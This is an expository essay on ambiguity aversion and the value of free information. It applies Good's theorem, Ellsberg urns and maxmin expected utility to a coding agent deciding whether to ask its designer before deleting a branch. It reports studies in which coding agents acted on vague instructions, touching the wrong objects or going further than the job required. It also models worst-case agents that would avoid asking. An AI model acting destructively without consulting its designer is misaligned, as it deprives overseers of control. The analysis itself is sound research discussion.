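# Ambiguity aversion and asking designers about intent: the value of information with multiple priors

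## Uncertain intent, ambiguity and the question an agent can ask

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over comparable options with unknown ones. Economists and philosophers have argued about it since the early 1960s. It matters for artificial agents because they seldom know exactly what their designers want. An agent can often ask, and the value of asking depends on how it handles its own uncertainty. If it has a single probability distribution over whatever it does not know, and picks the act with the highest expected utility (the average payoff weighted by probability), it never expects a free answer to leave it worse off. If it instead uses several distributions and judges each act by the least favourable one, it can prefer not to ask, and may even give something up to avoid the answer.

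The value of information is the value of deciding after getting an answer minus the value of deciding without it, both calculated with the agent's decision rule. "Designer" means the person whose wishes the agent is meant to serve, whether that person wrote its training objective or typed a one-line instruction.

### Why an instruction is only evidence

People mostly tell agents what to do through ordinary language or a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour. Either way, the person giving the instructions had only some situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this fact. In its main example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with those terrains in mind, but the robot then encounters lava. Her function gives lava an arbitrary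 score, so a robot that maximizes it as written may drive into the lava.

Their proposal is to treat the function Alice wrote as an observation about the function she wanted. For this the robot needs a model of how designers choose rewards. The paper assumes that a designer tends to write a function that produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she has in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃] )

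Here w\* is the true reward function, w̃ is the one Alice wrote, M̃ is the environment she pictured, and β is how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate for w\* given w̃. Since M̃ contains no lava, a true reward function that punishes lava explains w̃ as well as one that ignores it. So the robot is unsure about lava and fairly sure about grass, as it should be.

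The robot still needs a way to plan under this uncertainty. If it maximized expected reward, it would plan with the average of the candidate functions, and its uncertainty would not affect the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a sample of candidates and had the robot choose the route that did best under the worst function in the sample. They tested this in simulated grid worlds with lava on 5% of the test map. The robot reliably avoided the lava in the simple versions, where it had an explicit lava indicator, but did worse when it had to rely on a terrain classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and targets. They acknowledge that the robot also avoids unexpected good things, such as a giant pot of gold. In their discussion section, they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to the problem, but such questions are harder to combine with worst-case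 planning than this suggests.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, applied the idea to agents that write software. In 100 recorded exchanges between users and coding agents, they found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself. In their example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through already, so a literal retry charges customers twice. The user had not thought of the requirement to charge only once.

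An agent that asks a designer about intent may not get a correct answer, because the designer may not have a complete picture to share. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the term specification uncertainty for the state of a person who could write down their own preferences given enough time but, before doing that work, is unsure which written version would be right. The paper's model places this uncertainty in the designer, whereas most earlier work on reward uncertainty places it in the agent. A designer in this state can answer a question sincerely and still be wrong, and any account of when to ask has to allow for this.

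Current agents often do not ask. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five combinations of coding agent and model a set of routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting stale branches (parallel copies of a project's code on which someone can work without disturbing the rest). They kept each job the same and varied only how vaguely they worded the instruction. Among the runs in which an agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% touched the wrong object or went further than the job required. The agents were barely less likely to act when the wording placed the job on shared or production systems, where a mistake would spread and could not be undone. Ji and colleagues switched off confirmation prompts, so the figures describe what agents do when nothing forces them to stop and they must judge for themselves whether to ask.

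### Risk and ambiguity

An agent can be unsure in two different ways. The standard illustration, from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), uses two urns that each hold 100 balls, every one red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour. In the other, the number of red balls is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 100. A person names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins 100 dollars if the colour matches.

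Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within a given urn, but they preferred the 50/50 urn to the unknown one whether they were betting on red or on black. No single probability r of drawing red from the unknown urn can account for both preferences. Choosing the 50/50 urn for red implies that r is below one half. Choosing it for black implies that 1 − r is below one half, so r is above one half.

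The 50/50 urn involves risk, where the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, while the other urn involves ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Ellsberg tied ambiguity to the quality of a person's information, including how much there is, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. Someone can judge red and black equally likely in the unknown urn and still wonder how far to trust that judgement. A probability of 0.7 has the same effect in an expected-utility calculation whether it is based on thousands of similar cases or on a hunch, but Ellsberg's respondents did distinguish between well-supported and poorly supported probabilities.

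Ellsberg's evidence was informal. The bets were hypothetical, and the respondents included some of the leading economists and statisticians of the day. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the standard axioms. Leonard Savage, who had formulated the axioms, violated them and stood by his choice on reflection. Later experiments found the pattern many times, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) stresses that it is far from universal and cites some experiments in which it was rarer than the textbooks suggest. The entry also reports a deflationary reading, in which people may avoid the unknown urn because they suspect that the stranger offering the bets has rigged it. An expected-utility maximizer with that suspicion would avoid it too.

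### Sets of priors and the worst case

One way to represent ambiguity is to replace the single probability distribution with a set of them. A prior is a distribution an agent holds before receiving a piece of evidence, and a set of priors, or credal set, contains every distribution the agent treats as compatible with what it knows. The Stanford entry compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. For the unknown urn, the committee might have one member for every possible mix of balls.

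A committee still needs a rule for reaching a decision. The best-known rule is maxmin expected utility, which statisticians call Gamma-maximin. If C is the set of priors, f an act, u(f) the utility of what the act brings about, and E_P the expectation under a prior P, then the value of the act is

V(f) = min over all P in C of E_P[u(f)]

and the agent chooses the act with the highest V. In words, it works out the expected utility of an act under every prior, keeps the lowest figure, and compares acts by those lowest figures. With the prize worth 1 and no prize worth 0, a bet on either colour from the 50/50 urn has value 0.5. If C for the other urn runs from a 40% chance of red to a 60% chance, a bet on red there has value 0.4, and so has a bet on black. Ellsberg's majority pattern follows at once.

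In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler showed exactly which preferences this formula describes. They kept several axioms of ordinary expected utility theory, for instance that the agent can rank any two acts and ranks them consistently. They weakened the independence axiom, which normally requires that a preference for f over g survive when both acts are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third act has a constant payoff. Then they added uncertainty aversion: an agent indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. With the unknown urn, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so mixing the two bets removes the ambiguity. An agent satisfies all the axioms if and only if it behaves as though it had a utility function and a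 closed, convex set of priors (convex means that any weighted average of two priors in the set is also in it) and followed the formula above. Unless the agent is indifferent among all acts, its preferences determine that set uniquely.

The theorem does not require the agent to believe that the worst prior is the true one. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, describe the rule as a game against a malignant Nature that moves after the agent has chosen, but this is only a metaphor, at least where the uncertainty concerns a designer who wishes the agent no harm. They also point out that a wide set of priors can mean either that the agent knows little or that it is very cautious about what it knows, and that its choices alone do not separate the two. The planner in *Inverse Reward Design* is a special case of the rule in which each sampled reward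 function acts as a prior that is certain of one answer.

Full Bayesian updating applies Bayes' rule to every prior in a set C that gives the evidence E a positive probability, and keeps all the results. The updated set is {P(· | E) : P ∈ C, P(E) > 0}.

### The branch example

Suppose a programmer, here the designer, tells a coding agent to "clean up the repository", where a project's code and its history are stored. The agent finds an old branch. Deleting it is worth +1 if the designer wants it deleted and −1 if not, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The agent assigns probability c = 0.7 to the designer wanting the deletion. Before acting, it may ask the designer a yes/no question. The answer has reliability q, the probability that it matches the designer's real intent, whatever that intent is. Reliability can be below 1 because, as Liu and colleagues and Marklund and colleagues explain,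 the designer may have forgotten what is on the branch or may not yet have worked out what they want.

The question is free in the sense used in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016), which means that every outcome has the same utility whether or not the agent learns the answer. A friend's offer to reveal the ending of the novel one is reading is not free in this sense, because the answer would spoil the novel. In the branch example, the agent can still delete or leave the branch after the answer, with the same payoffs as before. Real questions take up a little of the designer's time, so treating them as free is an idealization, but a mild one for destructive acts. The prompt text in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tells an agent to confirm before it deletes a branch, because a pause does little harm and an unwanted deletion can do a great deal.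 It adds that an unfamiliar branch may be work in progress.

Take first an agent that knows q. Without asking, deletion has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, which beats 0, so the agent deletes. If it asks and obeys, it deletes only after a "yes". With probability 0.7q the designer wants the deletion and says yes, for a payoff of +1, and with probability 0.3(1 − q) the designer does not want it and says yes by mistake, for a payoff of −1. After a "no" the agent leaves the branch and gets 0. Asking and obeying is therefore worth

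0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

which exceeds 0.4 only when q is above 0.7. An agent that knows q does not have to obey, though. If the answer is too unreliable to change its mind it can delete regardless, and then asking has gained and lost nothing. So for any q from 0.5 upwards, the question is worth the larger of 0 and q − 0.7.

| Reliability q | Value of asking and obeying | Value of the question | Chance the designer wants deletion, after "yes" | Chance the designer wants deletion, after "no" |
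|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last column shows why there is a threshold. A "yes" only confirms what the agent was going to do anyway, so the question has value only if a "no" would stop the deletion. For that, the "no" must push the probability below one half, which requires an answer more reliable than the agent's initial guess of 0.7. At q = 0.9, a "no" lowers the agent's expected utility from 0.4 to 0, but before the answer arrives, asking is still worth 0.2 more than not asking. The value in the third column never drops below zero, and a theorem guarantees this for any agent that has a single prior and maximizes expected utility.

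Suppose the agent does not know q. It may have seen enough clean-up instructions to be confident about the 0.7 and yet have no record of how carefully this designer answers questions. Even a record might not settle the matter. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the permission prompts they see. Those users could be finding nearly every proposal sensible, or they could be clicking without reading. If the agent can establish only that q lies between 0.5, where the answer is no better than a coin toss, and 0.9, it has a set of priors, one for each value of q in that range, all with the same 0.7.

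Deleting without asking is worth 0.4 under every one of these priors, while asking and obeying is worth between 0.2 and 0.6, so whether asking is better depends on the prior. If the agent asks and the designer says no, full Bayesian updating widens its probability that the designer wants the branch gone from exactly 0.70 to a range of 0.21 to 0.70. This widening is called dilation, and it can happen whichever answer comes back. Other rules drop some of the priors after the answer. Maximum-likelihood updating, for example, keeps only those that made the answer most probable. What the agent concludes from the "no" therefore depends on its updating rule.

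## The Bayesian view that free information is never worth refusing

In the branch example, asking never hurt an agent that knew how reliable the designer's answers were. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the same holds for any agent that has a single prior and maximizes expected utility. His three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, replied to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. In Ayer's example, a bettor knows that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse, and knows much else about the race. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, then the probability that Eclipse wins given the jockey alone is as correct as the probability given everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the second probability. Good answered that acting on it has at least as high an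 expected payoff as acting on the first.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to two sources before Good: two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. She compared a person making a series of bets with more information and with less, and showed that the extra information never lowers the total expected gain. Leonard Savage proved a version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) took up the more general problem of when one source of information is better than another for every decision-maker. The condition is that adding random noise to the better source can reproduce the worse one. For example, flipping a 0.9-reliable answer at random 37.5% of the time gives a 0.6-reliable answer, so no Bayesian agent would prefer the 0.6-reliable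 one. Good's theorem covers the extreme case, where the worse source is pure noise and carries no information.

### The proof

An agent must choose one of several acts A_j. It does not know which of several states K_i holds, and a free question would bring exactly one of the answers e_k. Acting now is worth

max_j Σ_i P(K_i) U(A_j, K_i)

If the agent asks and hears e_k, it picks the act with the highest expected utility under its updated probabilities P(K_i | e_k). Before it knows which answer will come, it weights each case by P(e_k), so asking is worth

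Σ_k P(e_k) max_j Σ_i P(K_i | e_k) U(A_j, K_i)

By Bayes' theorem, P(e_k) P(K_i | e_k) equals P(K_i) P(e_k | K_i). Write g(k, j) for Σ_i P(K_i) P(e_k | K_i) U(A_j, K_i), which is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases where the answer is e_k. The two values become

asking first: Σ_k max_j g(k, j)

acting now: max_j Σ_k g(k, j)

Let b be the best act now. After each answer the agent can still choose b, so max_j g(k, j) is at least g(k, b). Adding this up over the answers gives the theorem. The two sides are equal only if some single act is best after every answer. Bradley and Steele put it as the average of the maximums being at least as high as the maximum average. With q = 0.9, the branch example gives these values of g:

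| | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act after each answer | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The argument needs a single prior in order to use Bayes' theorem. That step works because the agent uses one distribution P to weight the possible answers, to choose an act after hearing one, and to value acting at once. An agent who judges by the worst of several priors may use different priors for these calculations.

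Suppose the agent knows only that q lies between 0.5 and 0.9. After a "yes" it deletes the branch. After a "no", deletion looks worst under q = 0.9, where its expected utility is −0.59, so the agent leaves the branch. Before it asks, however, the worst prior for the plan of asking and obeying is q = 0.5, under which the plan is worth only 0.2, against 0.4 for deleting at once. If the agent foresees that it will obey the answer, it would rather not ask, and would give up any amount of utility below 0.2 to avoid the answer. Good's inequality holds under every prior in the set, but it doesn't cover this agent, which uses q = 0.9 to evaluate deletion after a "no" and q = 0.5 to evaluate the plan in advance.

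### What the proof takes for granted

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* (1990) spells out the theorem's assumptions, including expected utility in Savage's form, where an act neither causes the state nor is evidence about it. The theorem fails under evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good one would expect the world to be on learning that one had performed it. Skyrms's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the chooser would leave a visible thousand dollars alone. An evidential agent leaves the thousand and also refuses a free look into the closed box, because it knows that after looking it would take both the box and the thousand whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the box is empty.

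The answer must also be free, meaning that getting it involves no fees or delays and doesn't change the thing being asked about. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Asking a designer can have a similar effect, because a designer who has not yet worked out what to do with the branch may form a wish in response to the question.

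The argument assumes that the answers form a partition, meaning that exactly one arrives and the agent learns exactly which. Skyrms shows that this assumption can be relaxed a good deal, and Ramsey's version of the argument makes it easy to see why. If the agent gives probability p to the designer wanting the deletion, its best act is worth the larger of 0 and 2p − 1, a function whose graph bends upwards. An answer of reliability 0.9 moves p from 0.70 either to 0.95 (with probability 0.66) or to 0.21 (with probability 0.34), which average out to 0.70. Because the graph bends upwards, the average value at the two later points, 0.6, is higher than the value at 0.70, which is 0.4. Ramsey's version needs only that the agent's present probability is the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, so the agent need not be able to put what it learned into words.

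Finally, the agent must be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Skyrms gives two counterexamples in which this condition fails. A prisoner expects a mindworm to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser updates correctly and then picks the worst option.

### The case against ambiguity aversion

Most people think it is good sense to get information before acting, and many Bayesians take the theorem as an argument against every rival theory in which it fails. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* collects several such arguments. Wakker showed in 1988 that violating the independence axiom leads an agent to refuse free information. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that Bayesian decision theory with a single well-behaved prior was the only theory they knew of that never requires or permits paying to avoid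 free data.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein made this case most fully in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). It can be illustrated with another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. If both bets also pay out on yellow, most people switch to black, because exactly 60 balls are black or yellow.

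Now suppose the person learns, before choosing, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the choice makes no difference. If it is not, both games offer the same choice between red and black. Someone who considers only what can still happen, and who updates the same way in both games, will choose the same color in both. In one of the games, that choice contradicts what they preferred before the news.

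An ambiguity-averse agent can avoid the reversal by refusing to learn whether the ball is yellow. It can also learn this and let the yellow prize, which nobody can now win, affect its choice, much as people honour sunk costs. Or it can update differently in the two games, so that its beliefs about red and black depend on which bet it had hoped to make. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the first two are behaviour that "most economists would consider absurd or irrational", and they deny that beliefs adjusted to fit the payoffs are beliefs in any useful sense. They suspect that Ellsberg's respondents were applying a habit that serves people well when others can rig the odds. Their argument is powerful because it needs only the Ellsberg choices, not a particular theory of them, although Siniscalchi has replied that an agent that foresees its own later choices can sensibly refuse information.

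People who build agents can choose the decision rule, so whether ambiguity aversion is worth building in matters more to them than how common it is. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as So8res, argued in 2014 that it is not worth building in. In one of his examples, an agent knows only that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and another does the reverse. An agent with any single probability for heads would find at least one of the bets worth taking. An agent that judges each bet by its lowest expected value puts both at −6 cents and turns both down, though it would take them as a pair, which pays 10 cents for certain. If it faces decisions one at a time, it may never be offered the pair.

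In *Knightian uncertainty*, a later post in the series, Soares argues that the rule does not even make an agent cautious. Suppose an agent must open drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes it faces. Drawer B holds a sure gain of 2 dollars in one box and 10 in the other. In the poorer box, drawer A holds a gamble that loses 1,000 dollars 99% of the time but has a rare prize large enough to make its expected value higher than 2 dollars. The worst-case agent plans for the poorer box and opens drawer A. It guards against the ambiguity about the boxes but takes the known gamble, as any expected-value maximizer would. The example corrects a common misreading of the rule more than it refutes the rule, since Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms imply caution only about ambiguity.

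Soares also complains that the agent stays defensive no matter how well things go for it. That is true when the set contains extreme priors that no evidence can move, such as "certainly heads" and "certainly tails", but not in general. An agent with a long record of a designer's answers can narrow its range for q.

Soares's positive advice is to put caution into the payoffs, which handles asking much better than the worst-case rule does. Suppose the payoff of an unwanted deletion is −3 instead of −1. Deleting without asking is then worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so an ordinary expected-utility agent leaves the branch alone. A question with reliability 0.9 is now worth 0.54 to the agent, up from 0.2. Soares allows that worst-case thinking can be a useful heuristic for people, who are overconfident and bet money and time rather than utility. But his case against it for ideal agents assumes that the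 utilities already include everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned to worst-case planning because designers often leave things out. A Bayesian can answer that the agent should give real weight to candidate reward functions under which lava or deletion is a disaster. This is a good answer to the extent that the agent can think of those candidates.

### An agent that doubts its own updating

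Neth challenges the theorem within expected utility theory. Good's proof assumes the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and Neth thinks no agent should be. A stroke could change how a person reasons, and psychologists have documented many ways people misjudge evidence. Neth notes that AI agents can malfunction too. The argument depends on the agent's doubt, so it applies even to an agent that always updates correctly.

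In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. She can bet nothing, bet on either side to win or lose 1 dollar, or bet on either side to win 2 dollars or lose 10. If she sees the first toss and updates correctly, she thinks the same side has a 2/3 chance of coming up again, takes the 1-dollar bet on it, and expects to gain 1/3 of a dollar. But she gives probability ε to becoming so overconfident that she takes the larger bet, which by her current estimate loses 2 dollars on average. The expected value of looking is therefore (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars. This is negative when ε exceeds 1/7, so maximizing expected utility then requires her not to look.

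In the branch example, even an agent's tiny doubt about its own response to the answer can make asking a mistake. An agent that knows q is 0.6 should delete the branch whatever the designer says, because a "no" lowers the probability only from 0.70 to 0.61. If it assigns probability ε to overreacting to a "no" and leaving the branch, asking is worth −0.1ε. But at q = 0.9, an agent with probability ε of wrongly ignoring a "no" still expects to gain 0.2(1 − ε) from asking.

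Neth generalizes this by defining the value of information as the expected utility of whatever the agent predicts it will do after learning, minus that of its best act now, both judged by its present beliefs. If the agent is certain that it will update correctly, Good's result follows. If it has any doubt, and its possible mistakes are independent of which act is really best, then the value of information is negative for some decision, and doubt can never raise that value. Neth concludes that the Bayesian objection to ambiguity aversion is much weaker, since expected utility theory sometimes requires refusing free information too. The off-switch game, a model of when a machine lets a person shut it down, also relies on information never having negative value.

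Ann refuses to look because she fears she will make what she now regards as a mistake. The worst-case agent with q between 0.5 and 0.9 refuses to ask even though it is certain that it will follow its own rule perfectly, and a Bayesian can still object to the rule for that reason. But a rational agent does not always accept free information, so the Bayesian objection to ambiguity aversion must also assume that the agent trusts its own future reasoning.

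### Answers that do not form a partition

*The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) keeps the assumption that agents trust themselves but challenges the assumption that their possible evidence forms a partition. Suppose someone about to look at a wall is 99% confident that it is red and 1% confident that it is white under red light. It will look red either way. Suppose also that looking gives them the evidence "the wall is red" in both cases, so that in the second case their evidence is false. Then they know in advance that looking will raise their confidence to 100% whether or not the wall is red. Das calls such an inquiry biased. If they can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and a sure 0.995, they now value the bet at 0.99 and would take the sure payment. After looking, they would take the bet, so they should choose before they look.

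Requiring evidence to be true does not always help. In another of Das's cases, a wall is probably red and made of sandalwood, but the person assigns probability 0.005 to the colour being a trick of the light and 0.005 to the smell being perfume, and knows that the two tricks cannot occur together. If the light is deceptive, they learn only that the wall is sandalwood, and if the smell is deceptive, they learn only that it is red. Their confidence that it is both rises in every case, from 0.99 to 1 if neither trick occurs and to about 0.995 if one does, even though the wall is then not both. Das proves that for any biased way of updating, there is some decision that the agent does better to make before learning.

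A coding agent could make the first of these errors. Suppose it can also archive the branch, which is worth 0.5 whatever the designer wants, and suppose the designer approves every prompt without reading it. If the agent treats each approval as proof that the designer wants the branch deleted, its probability for that will rise from 0.7 to 1 whenever it asks. It will then delete a branch it would otherwise have archived, even though deletion is worth only 0.4 at its original probability.

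Good's theorem holds when the agent's possible bodies of evidence form a partition, but it doesn't require one. Das cites Geanakoplos's 1989 proof that the theorem still holds if the evidence is always true, the agent's evidence always entails that the agent has that evidence, and any two possible bodies of evidence are either incompatible or nested, meaning that one entails the other. Dorst has argued that rational inquiry always has this nested structure. Das replies that sight and smell can fail independently, in which case their evidence need not be nested.

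One response is that evidence concerns only how things appear, so the person at the wall learns "it looks red". Das thinks this leads to scepticism, because people would need some reason, prior to all experience, for trusting appearances. This problem is much smaller for an agent that receives typed replies. It can record that the designer typed "yes" and use q to represent its doubt about whether the designer meant it. "Typed yes" and "typed no" form a partition, so Good's theorem applies again for an agent with a single prior that trusts its own updating.

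## The view that refusing information can be rational

Good's theorem does not cover an agent that ranks its options by their lowest expected value across several priors, and free information can leave such an agent worse off. Bradley and Steele show this with a bet on two urns. Urns X and Y hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colors are split between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. The agent can bet on black, which wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, or decline and get 0.

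Whatever the split, the chance of black before anyone reveals the coin toss is 0.5. The bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 under every prior in the agent's set, so the agent takes it. Now suppose it can first find out which urn the coin picked. If it hears "X", the chance of black equals the share of black marbles in X, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet is worth anything from −1 to 3. Under the worst-case rule, the agent compares −1 with 0 and declines. If it hears "Y", it declines for the same reason. Because it can foresee this, it values finding out at 0 and staying ignorant at 1, and would pay any amount below 1 to stay ignorant.

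The urn's name is useful by ordinary standards. An agent certain that all the black marbles were in X would bet only after hearing "X", and would expect 1.5 from this instead of 1. An agent certain that they were all in Y would gain as much by betting only after hearing "Y". No prior in the set makes the information harmful to someone who acts on that prior alone, but which urn to bet on depends on the prior.

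### Dilation

Whichever urn's name the agent hears, its probability for black dilates, widening from 0.5 to the whole range. Good described this effect in 1974, seven years after his theorem, and in 1993 Seidenfeld and Wasserman worked out which sets of priors are prone to it. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), Wasserman and Seidenfeld describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision and point out that it conflicts with the Ramsey–Good result.

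Dilation is uniform in that every possible answer widens the range of probabilities. Ordinary information also often leaves people less sure than they were, as when a second doctor contradicts the first, but some other answer would have left them surer. In the urn bet, hearing "X" raises the probability of black under some priors and lowers it under others, which pushes the probabilities apart. Hearing "Y" has the opposite effect under each prior, so it also pushes them apart.

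Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004) gave a more familiar case. A doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. She knows how common each disease is, then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but she has no idea how address and disease are related. Many doctors would disregard the address, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that this is the best policy by the worst-case standard. The treatment that is best on the overall rates has the same expected result whatever the relation between address and disease, because its result depends only on the disease. Any policy that uses the address has a worst case at least as bad.

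Suppose tuberculosis has probability 1/3 and the doctor only wants to name the right disease. If she ignores the address and says flu, she is wrong a third of the time. If she updates every prior on the address, her probability for tuberculosis dilates to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the worst-case rule then has her toss a coin. She is now wrong half the time, whatever the true relation between address and disease.

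Their proof needs the doctor's set to contain every possible relation between address and disease. With partial knowledge the best policy depends on details of the problem. But they also find trouble for a kind of Bayesian, one who picks a single prior for convenience and does not really believe it. Say tuberculosis has probability p, and the doctor treats every possible link between neighbourhood and disease as equally likely. She has seen one patient from this neighbourhood, who had tuberculosis. Her probability that the next patient from there has it too is

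4p / (p + 3)

which for p = 0.45 is 0.52. One case has changed her diagnosis from flu to tuberculosis. If the neighbourhood has no bearing on the disease, she will now be wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%. As cases accumulate the problem fades. The Bayesian then does almost as well as the doctor who ignores addresses in the worst case, and much better in most other cases, so this is an argument for ignoring information only while there is little of it.

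### The branch example with an unknown reliability

In the branch example, the designer's reply corresponds to the urn's name. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether the designer will read its question as "may I delete this?" or as "should I keep this?". A "yes" could then mean the opposite of what it seems to, and the agent knows only that q, the answer's reliability, is between 0.2 and 0.8. After either answer, its probability that the designer wants the deletion ranges from 0.37 to 0.90. At 0.37, deletion has an expected utility of −0.26, so the agent leaves the branch alone whatever the designer says. Without asking, it would have deleted the branch with an expected utility of 0.4, so asking lowers its expected utility by 0.4.

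The table repeats the calculation for other ranges. The agent updates every prior in its set, applies the worst-case rule after the answer, and knows in advance that it will do this.

| Range for q | Chance deletion is wanted, after "yes" | After "no" | When the agent deletes | Worth of asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.37–0.90 | 0.37–0.90 | never | 0 | −0.4 |
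| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.61–0.70 | always | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.70–0.95 | 0.21–0.70 | after "yes" | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.78–0.95 | 0.21–0.61 | after "yes" | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.21–0.37 | after "yes" | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The agent that declines to ask, whose range for the designer's reliability is 0.5 to 0.9, would prefer a less reliable designer. If the range stopped at 0.6, no answer would change the agent's mind, so asking would be harmless. When the top of the range is 0.9, a "no" might be very reliable, and that possibility is enough to make the agent obey it. But the bottom of the range is still 0.5, and obeying is a poor plan if the designer is that unreliable.

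The agent can refuse the question even without dilation, as the range from 0.6 to 0.9 shows. Here a "yes" raises the probability above 0.70 under every prior and a "no" lowers it below 0.70 under every prior, yet the agent would still give up as much as 0.1 to avoid the question. For any range that starts at 0.5 or above, the question is worth nothing if the top of the range is 0.7 or less, and is worth the bottom of the range minus 0.7 if the top is above 0.7. So the agent refuses exactly when it is unsure whether the designer's answer is better than its own guess.

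### Why every such theory refuses some information

The worst-case rule is only one way to be averse to ambiguity. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that other rules face the same problem whenever they break the independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had to weaken.

Suppose a person prefers lottery B to lottery A and must choose between two mixtures that depend on the roll of a die. The first gives her A if the die shows six and a fixed lottery C otherwise. The second gives her B on a six and C otherwise. Because she prefers B to A, independence requires her to prefer the second mixture, but suppose she prefers the first. Before she chooses, she can find out for free whether the die showed six. If she finds out that it did, she will choose B, because she then faces a choice between A and B. If it did not, she gets C. Finding out therefore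 amounts to choosing the second mixture. If she stays ignorant, she can have the first, which she prefers, so she turns the information down.

Any violation of independence can take this form, so a person who never declines free information must satisfy the axiom. Wakker worked with known probabilities but noted that the argument carries over to unknown ones, with Savage's sure-thing principle in place of independence. That principle requires a preference between two acts to stay the same when a payoff they share is changed in both. Ellsberg's respondents violated it when they switched colours after yellow was made a winning colour in both bets.

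Wakker meant this as a defence of expected utility. A referee objected that the argument assumed dynamic consistency, which means that a person still prefers, after getting an answer, the plan she preferred before it. That would have made the argument circular, because dynamic consistency is more or less equivalent to independence. Wakker replied that the person only has to foresee what she will choose after a six. She need not approve of that choice, and she may wish she could commit to A in advance. He was more worried about a different circularity. Whenever someone declines information, a defender of independence can say that it was not really free, because it brought fear, responsibility or effort. Wakker accepted that one could read the paper as a proposal about how to set up decision problems and only partly as an argument.

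Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, called the defence ingenious but noted its assumption that a mixture of lotteries is just the single lottery one gets by multiplying out the probabilities. Economists call this assumption reduction, and some later work drops it.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld counted the avoidance of free data against every rival to ordinary Bayesian theory, and their 2008 paper includes a sequential problem much like the two-urn bet. They and Wakker agree with the defenders of ambiguity aversion that ambiguity-averse agents will sometimes refuse free information, but disagree with them about whether this is a fault.

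### Information and commitment

The economist Marciano Siniscalchi gives the fullest defence of this view. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had argued that a sensible person would be embarrassed by the Ellsberg choices after seeing their consequences. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that Al-Najjar and Weinstein are wrong to call the refusal an aversion to information.

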